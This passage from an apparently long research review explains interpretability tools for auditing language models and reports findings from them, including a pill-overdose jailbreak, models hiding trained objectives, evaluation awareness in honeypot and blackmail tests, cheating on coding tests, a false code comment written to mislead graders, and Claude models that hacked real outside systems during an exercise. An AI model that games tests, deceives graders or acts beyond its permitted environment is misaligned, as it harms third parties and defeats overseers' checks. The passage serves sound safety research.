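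One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On average, the model gave its preferred next word a probability of 0.57, and switching off the six neurons changed that by 0.42. The researchers then kept these six on, along with four neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and switched off all the others in the same six layers. That left 10 of 86,016 neurons running, and the probability changed by only 0.08.

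Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, because the others compensated. A researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron ruined the prediction.

Coverage is still low. For 10.3% of new prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons accounted for what at least one layer contributed, compared with 3% for random groups. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that accounted for twelve or more layers. A language model sorted the groups by function and put 42.3% of them under common phrases such as "each other", and 3.7% under retrieval and computation. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate. The method also examines only the last position in the prompt, so it misses anything the model worked out at earlier positions. Most of what it explains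 so far is routine, whereas a plan to deceive someone would probably involve many positions and few repeated phrases.

### Handing the work to language models

Language models can now do much of the work that made tracing slow. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to group and name them. Its groups included one for the intermediate place on 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one.

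At that price, researchers can look for circuits without knowing what they want to find. Patel and colleagues labeled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another model select the 10 most interesting, and judged two of those worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork" as the next word. Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, apparently because the model was on course to produce "Fork of the Flathead River". The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. Patel and colleagues tested it only on Gemma 2 2B, a small model.

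*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the tracing as well as the labelling. The system groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push towards the same outputs, though people still had to choose the number of groups. One language model describes each group, and another scores the description by using it to predict the group's behaviour. On eight groups from the Texas circuit, the automatic descriptions of what activated a group scored 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's. The automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's.

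They then used the system to study a jailbreak. A rushed user complains that the model's advice has been "ridiculous" and mentions five leftover pills, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes tells the user to take all five. It gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. When the researchers switched off 13 neurons that responded to "pills", that rate rose to 88%, so those neurons had been reducing harmful advice (although about a fifth of the replies were now incoherent). Another group of 23 neurons responded to "ridiculous". Doubling their activations raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%, and switching them off lowered it to 12%. A developer with only the transcripts would know that the jailbreak worked, but would have to guess which words caused it to work and what they did inside the model.

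More ambitious systems try to do the research itself. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in a circuit, proposes hypotheses about what the components do, and designs experiments to test them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that software increasingly finds circuits, but people still do most of the explaining. It tests agents partly on transformers derived from known programs, so their explanations can be compared with a correct one. This is a better test than the Dallas question, because an agent may have seen the published answer to that question in training.

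### What a circuit adds to a probe

A probe can detect that a model recognizes a name, for example, but a circuit can show why recognizing it leads to a false answer. When Haiku acts as an assistant, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that this suppression caused Haiku to give a false answer when asked to name a paper by a particular researcher. The name was familiar enough to suppress the default features, but Haiku could not correctly name one of the researcher's papers. A probe for familiar names would have correctly detected that the name was familiar, without indicating that the answer would be false.

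Steering can show that a model uses a feature, but not what else led to the same answer. Anthropic had trained a model to give answers that the model believed automatic graders would favour, including chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered chocolate. Features for the graders' biases were active, and steering against them changed the answer to vegetables. In the graph, however, these features contributed only weakly, and most of the push towards chocolate came from ordinary recipe features. The steering result alone could have suggested that the bias features were the main cause. The graph suggests that training had also created a direct tendency to recommend chocolate, which might remain if a developer removed only the influence of the bias features.

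The difference matters most when a model's written reasoning looks sound. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues traced a calculation in which Haiku already had a target answer. It worked backwards from the target and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. A probe might detect that the model represented the target, but a model that calculated its answer without working backwards could represent it too. The circuit showed that the target had determined the reasoning.

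Lindsey and colleagues think tracing a model's computation could eventually help auditors look for deception and hidden goals. But they see a very significant chance that their current method would miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing suspicious would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

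## Translating internal states into plain language

Attribution graphs take even a trained person a long time to interpret. A description in ordinary English would be much quicker to read, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations, or to report on themselves. But language models sometimes make things up, so these descriptions can be false even when they are fluent.

### Activation oracles

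An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations of another model, called the target. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the targets, or training them further on new examples.

A question to the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first two question marks are placeholders for two vectors of activations, recorded while the target read a film review. At each placeholder, software adds the target's vector v to the oracle's own running vector h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

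h_new = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the software scales it to the same length, giving (0, 5), and adds it to h to get (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, which vary in length.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, it predicted the words just before or after the place the activations came from. Researchers can make any number of these prediction examples from ordinary text.

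Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracle could recover information that a target model withholds. They used 20 models fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Given activations from prompts that didn't contain the word, the oracle identified it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a model that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. These tests were well outside the oracle's training, which included no activations from fine-tuned models.

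The oracle still often failed to recover facts that the models had learned. The researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, and the models could then answer over 80% of open-ended questions about them. When the oracle was given only the activations for a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for her favourite food or sport, it was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the activations may not have contained every fact. The oracle also guesses when it can't determine the answer, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

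### Does the oracle read the activations?

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks. In one set of tests, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic, and some of the specific answers were invented.

They also identified a problem called text inversion. Because so much of the training rewards recovering nearby words, an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. The answer may be correct, but anyone with the transcript could have given it.

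To test for this, the researchers gave a model maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information. They picked neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning about both kinds of problem. The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information.

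An oracle can also answer from information in its own weights rather than from the activations it is given. Qwen3 models conceal facts about topics that the Chinese government censors. The oracle appeared to reveal these facts, but it was itself a fine-tuned Qwen3, so its weights already contained them. It sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations.

Users can check for both problems by asking the oracle the same question without activations, and by asking an ordinary model that sees only the text. In one experiment, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed the cases that a model could answer from the preceding text. The oracle therefore seems to get some information from the activations. It also detected that the researchers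 had steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, before the text showed any change.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) shows that better training helps. The researchers wrote training questions about what a model would say later in its reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

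They also recommend asking the same question several times. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Asking repeatedly doesn't catch errors the oracle makes consistently. In Jakkli and colleagues' tests, one oracle kept predicting 10 and 12 as the answers to arithmetic problems, regardless of the problem.

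### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also put an idea into the oracle's head, so to speak. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is an easy guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with a method that needs no question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses activations and then rebuilds them, but the compressed version is English text:

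1. **Record.** The target model processes some text, and software saves the activations h at one position and one layer.
2. **Describe.** A copy of the target, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
3. **Reconstruct.** Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces a vector ĥ. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from.
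4. **Train.** The error is ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward, teaches the verbalizer to write explanations that lead to smaller errors. At the same time, ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

The researchers report how much of the variation in the activations the reconstructions capture:

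share explained = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

If the average squared error is 0.3 and the average squared distance from the mean is 1, the share of variance explained is 70%. The versions for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

This procedure doesn't require the verbalizer's output to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer could write "bananas" whenever the original text was about tax law, and the score could still be excellent if the reconstructor learned what "bananas" stood for. The verbalizer could also score well by copying out the original text.

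Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two other methods to keep the text readable. Before reinforcement learning, they train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model might be thinking about as it read a passage. During reinforcement learning, they penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from how it wrote at the start. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

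### What the explanations get right and wrong

A low error doesn't show that an explanation is true, so the researchers also used five tests where they knew what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

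To check whether the explanations contained a private code, researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. A code that depended on exact wording should have stopped working, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

They also checked the explanations' claims about the original text and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true.

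These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims that the model is suspicious or is planning something are much harder to check, so Anthropic reads the explanations for recurring themes and looks for independent evidence, such as attribution graphs or training data.

Editing an explanation is another way to test it. For the rhyme about the starving rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, along with related words. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the results. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

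In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstructing an activation well from a text only shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text can still be wrong about what the activation does in the model. They accept that edits can show that an activation affects the output, but say this doesn't establish whether the activation is a belief, a record of the instructions or something else.

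Later results support part of their argument. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with longer training, reconstruction kept improving while the explanations became less useful on some tests, including one on how a model solved maths problems. They also found that directly rewarding true claims throughout training made the explanations vague, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. Using this reward only in a short phase at the end made the explanations' claims more accurate with little harm to other abilities.

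The same study provides good evidence that explanations can reveal information that a model encodes but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the native language of an essay's author. It usually guessed better from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself.

Text inversion seems to be less of a problem here than it was for oracles. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. All three read the same text, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, which it could not have done from the text alone.

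### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the method helps an investigator. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained, like the model that recommended chocolate for soup, to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in training. It had learned of 52 such biases from documents about an invented Oxford study. An AI agent investigated the target with questions and various tools, and succeeded if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models.

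According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new method won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without the method won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then found explanations describing this as a known bias of reward models.

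This is an improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. They also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might lack, because the researchers read the activations at a layer where earlier work had found features for reward-model bias. A version trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they did well without the new method and gained nothing from adding it.

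The verbalizer also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every position it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor working with a longer transcript has to choose which positions to explain, and could miss the ones that matter.

### Can the descriptions predict behaviour?

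An explanation that identifies why a model did something should help predict what the model would do without that cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although it could return numbers higher than "max". Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

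They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could use one of the three tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agents.

The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A list of what a model represents is useful for finding a secret, but it doesn't explain why the model acted as it did.

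These were mostly ordinary mistakes and quirks, and the tools have done better with models trained to hide something. To investigate ordinary behaviour, a user with access to the model can edit the prompt and run it again. A full investigation, with several edits, cost about one or two dollars. The same method can test an explanation from any of these tools if the explanation makes a specific claim about a cause.

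### Introspection adapters

Oracles and natural language autoencoders describe what a model represents at a particular moment, whereas an introspection adapter gets a model to describe behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each to have a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. In a final stage, they trained the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

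They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to disclose them. An investigating agent could question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool.

The adapter also worked on some very different models. On a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit reward-model biases, it revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, while the model disclosed only 2 without it. But it never revealed that the model's aim was to get high scores from reward models. The natural language autoencoder had roughly the opposite result on a similar model. It helped agents find the common cause of the odd habits but didn't significantly increase how many they found.

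The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. When a model has none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately did badly on tests, which ten other methods had failed to detect reliably. It reported this kind of behaviour in 33% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models that weren't doing it, so a single report is weak evidence. An auditor can compare the suspect model's rate with the rate for models known not to have the behaviour, and then give the suspect model tasks that should bring it out.

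The adapter also works less well on behaviour that was already in the original model. It correctly reported two hidden behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% of the time when they were there from the start. Yet a developer may want to know about unwanted behaviour in the same model it would use to build the adapter.

### Do models notice injected concepts?

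It would be simpler to ask a model about its internal state without any special training, but the answer may only imitate how people explain themselves, as with Haiku's account of how it added two numbers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

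To represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the resulting vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as correct only if it reported an injected thought before naming the concept, because a model that had already written about bread could have inferred the injection from its own words.

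Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable. But the result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognized the injection.

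In another experiment, Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say this. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had injected "bread" into its earlier activations, it often said the word was intentional and made up a reason. This suggests that the model's answer draws on its earlier internal state, but that its explanation of that state can be made up. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected something and named the right concept. Other details in its reports, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", may have no basis in its activations.

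Training can improve a model's ability to report its internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learned to report injected concepts and correctly named "volcano", which was not in its training examples. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detect injections best when they act as the assistant they were trained to be. This suggests that the ability comes largely from the training that takes place after a model has learned to predict text.

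A model's denial can be wrong even when its activations contain the right answer. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied noticing an injection, although its internal layers showed clear signs of detecting one. These signs weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

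## What these methods have shown about individual AI systems

Companies have begun to use these methods to test particular models before release and to find out what went wrong afterwards. The most detailed examples come from Anthropic, which has published studies of several of its own models. Anthropic also sells these models, so it matters whether anyone can confirm its findings by other means.

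### A hidden objective planted on purpose

Auditors looking for a secret aim in a commercial model would have no known answer to check their conclusions against. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to have a secret aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to test natural language autoencoders, and they describe how the model acquired its aim.

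The first stage of training used text about the 52 reward-model biases in the invented Oxford study, which ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, examples and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to identify the objective behind these behaviors, not just the behaviors themselves.

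In the early experiments, success depended on access to the training data. Anthropic reports that some interpretability tools helped auditors win by helping them trace the behaviour back to the data that had caused it. Bricken and colleagues then gave the audit to AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents.

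The autoencoder may therefore have helped partly by finding incriminating text. This would help little with an objective that no document describes, such as one a model inferred from hints scattered across its training data. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better in this respect, since they occasionally succeeded without any access to the data.

More data didn't always help either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with access to only the first-stage documents did better than agents with access to everything. The agents seemed to expect misbehaviour to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched that data when they had it. Without it, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

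Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. The answer was written in a set of documents, and the agents knew from their instructions that there was something to find. With a real model, the answer may not be written down, and an auditor may not know whether there is anything to find.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its suspicion of tests

Anthropic faced a less artificial problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in 2025. The model behaved very well in safety tests, but its responses often mentioned that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how researchers looked inside the model to find out whether it behaved well only because it recognized the tests.

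To find what had changed during training, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the ten features whose activation had grown most on tests of misbehaviour represented fake or fictional content. In one set of these tests, called honeypots, the model gets a tempting chance to do something wrong. The researchers measured the features only on the text of the honeypot prompts, so they couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

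A second method exaggerates the difference between two models when choosing each token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If a word that begins a remark about testing scores 2 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1 in the older Claude Sonnet 4, its amplified score is 3 when α is 1. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its reply. In one example, the amplified model mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 didn't, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may have represented a suspicion of being tested without expressing it.

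Neither result shows that the suspicion affected what the model did, so the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to the suspicion. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

| Test | How often the model normally said it was a test | Normal rate of misbehaviour | Highest rate after steering |
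|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most directions had a smaller effect than the strongest ones in the table, and some had none. As a control, the researchers steered with equal strength along ten random autoencoder features. The model didn't misbehave on any honeypot in this test, so strong steering alone doesn't explain the increase in misbehavior.

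In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant whose company emails showed that it had broken the rules. A scan was about to uncover this, but during a maintenance window the assistant could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to do so, and it didn't mention a test. When researchers steered it away from its internal direction for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered model may therefore have recognized the test without saying so. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when models misbehave, so the steering may simply have made its reasoning worse.

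Steering also can't show how much a feature matters when nobody interferes with it. To check this, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 honeypots. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which ones would contain misbehaviour. The suspicion seems to have had some effect on ordinary behaviour, but it explained little of the variation between replies.

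Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved slightly better on honeypots than unsteered Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that training had improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to recognize tests. Anthropic also points out that the effect doesn't require strategic deception, because recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

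Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, had the same worry. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognizing tests. This doubt about the behavioural results is compatible with the findings of the steering experiment but doesn't replicate them.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, steering away from one direction, which represents being tested as opposed to having a conversation, moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits. Most of the increase came from the model complying with harmful requests or with harmful instructions from an operator. The other directions had much smaller effects.

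This could mean that the model helps people misuse it more often in real life than in tests. It could also mean that checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with a suspicious request from a real user.

Misbehaviour stayed near zero on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. On the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but an activation oracle still detected signs of suspicion in a fairly high share of replies. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model would do if it had no suspicion.

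Natural language autoencoders allowed the researchers to look more widely for cases where a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. In one reply, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test. But an autoencoder's explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

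A single explanation could be made up, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often such explanations appeared. They generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens per transcript and had another model judge whether it indicated awareness of a test. One positive explanation was enough to count the whole transcript. By this measure, Anthropic found awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested. It found awareness in 26% of transcripts from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

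Because one positive result is enough to count a transcript, the chance of a false alarm grows with the transcript's length, as it did for the deception probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate from 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own coding work. The method flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 tests and benchmarks, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

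Because nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, the researchers tested them indirectly, by changing things that ought to affect whether it suspects a test. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the measured rate on all six tests, and steering it away lowered the rate. The researchers also made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run an experiment. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

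These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model is suspicious. On the blackmail test, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model openly voiced it. The randomly chosen tokens usually fell outside the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion, and even explanations of nearby tokens didn't mention it.

Anthropic reported a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. The model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, and it mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. But this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

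### Odd behaviour traced to its cause

The Opus 4.6 audit also used these tools to investigate specific faults. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In five transcripts, natural language autoencoders showed that the model represented the eventual language long before writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as someone whose first language wasn't English.

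This led the researchers to suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is one of the best results in the field because the explanation led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to give a wrong answer. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. An auditor might reasonably suspect that the model was hiding something.

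The explanations indicated that the model had computed 491 before using the tool and then used its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model reported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the autoencoder, also showed the early calculation and that it had more influence than the tool's result. The evidence for the early calculation is therefore stronger than the evidence about intent, which depends on when a word like "deception" appeared in the explanations.

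The researchers also gave Opus 4.6 a toy task with a clearer conflict. A user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt (the operator's instructions) rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, though explanations of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those explanations and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, it chose odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

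This is better evidence than their earlier experiment with the rhyming rabbit, because the edit here didn't mention which numbers to choose. In the rabbit experiment, putting the word "mouse" in an explanation might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse".

A more worrying example came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one task prohibited macros, a kind of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The false line is suspicious on its own, but the explanations also suggest why the model wrote it, describing it as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task.

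### Emotions and unspoken thoughts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts such as desperation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that because training pushes models to act like a character with human characteristics, they may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

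This could matter for safety because the representations affect behaviour. In one experiment, the model repeatedly failed to write code that passed a set of tests, and eventually cheated by writing code that worked only for those tests. The activations associated with desperation grew stronger just before it cheated. The researchers could move its rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70% by steering the model along the direction associated with desperation.

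The steering result shows that the representation can cause cheating, but not that the model feels desperate. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford University, suggests that developers could use such findings for "a kind of psychiatric monitoring". It also says it is debatable whether the findings reveal anything about emotions in biological brains.

The Opus 4.6 audit shows how hard such monitoring could be to interpret. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers in apparent distress. In one case it repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 but kept writing 48, and joked that a demon had possessed it. Anthropic found that training had wrongly rewarded the answer 48. An attribution graph traced the final answer to a feature for saying "48", which was already active while the model was processing the problem.

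A feature for panic and anxiety was active during this episode. But it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress, and in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes. A monitor using this feature would therefore flag many cases where the written reasoning looked calm, and a developer would have to decide whether each was a false alarm or a sign of something missing from the written reasoning.

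The second project looked for thoughts that a model uses but doesn't write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the part of human mental activity that people can describe and deliberately use, such as a plan for where to go shopping. Some theories of consciousness call this part a global workspace. It excludes most of what the brain does, such as adjusting posture.

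The researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens to search for internal representations that a model could put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes with each input. They found a small, changing set of unspoken words for what the model was reasoning about. These words were neither copies of the prompt nor predictions of the next token.

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, these representations also carry the intermediate steps of reasoning, which in the Dallas question would mean identifying Texas. If a model kept a plan in this workspace without writing it down, an auditor might be able to read it there. But the method finds thoughts the model could put into words, so it could miss a plan represented in another way.

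The workspace finding has had more outside scrutiny than the emotion work. Anthropic published it with commentaries, including one by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, and one by Neel Nanda that includes an independent replication of some of the results on an open model. While the research was still under way, Dehaene and Naccache discussed whether Claude has a conscious workspace, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

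### Did the models know the internet was real?

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how Anthropic used several of these methods in September 2026 to investigate four accidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to hack a practice target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

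Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases in July. At the time, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

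The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic first tested whether the model could have recognized that its surroundings were real. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions.

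The researchers then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to its plan, clearer signs that the system was real raised the share of replies acknowledging that possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had before. It abandoned its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

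Other behavioural tests supported the same conclusion. When the researchers interrupted the model to ask about possible harm, it acknowledged some in 13% of cases, or 27% when they told it that its answer was a private note. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after it had worked for three more turns.

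The researchers then examined the model's activations with two tools. One, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that described the surroundings as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps", none of which the model had written, had raised scores at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

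The other tool was a natural language autoencoder. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's explanations suggested that the surroundings were real. For example, when the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, the explanation described a real one.

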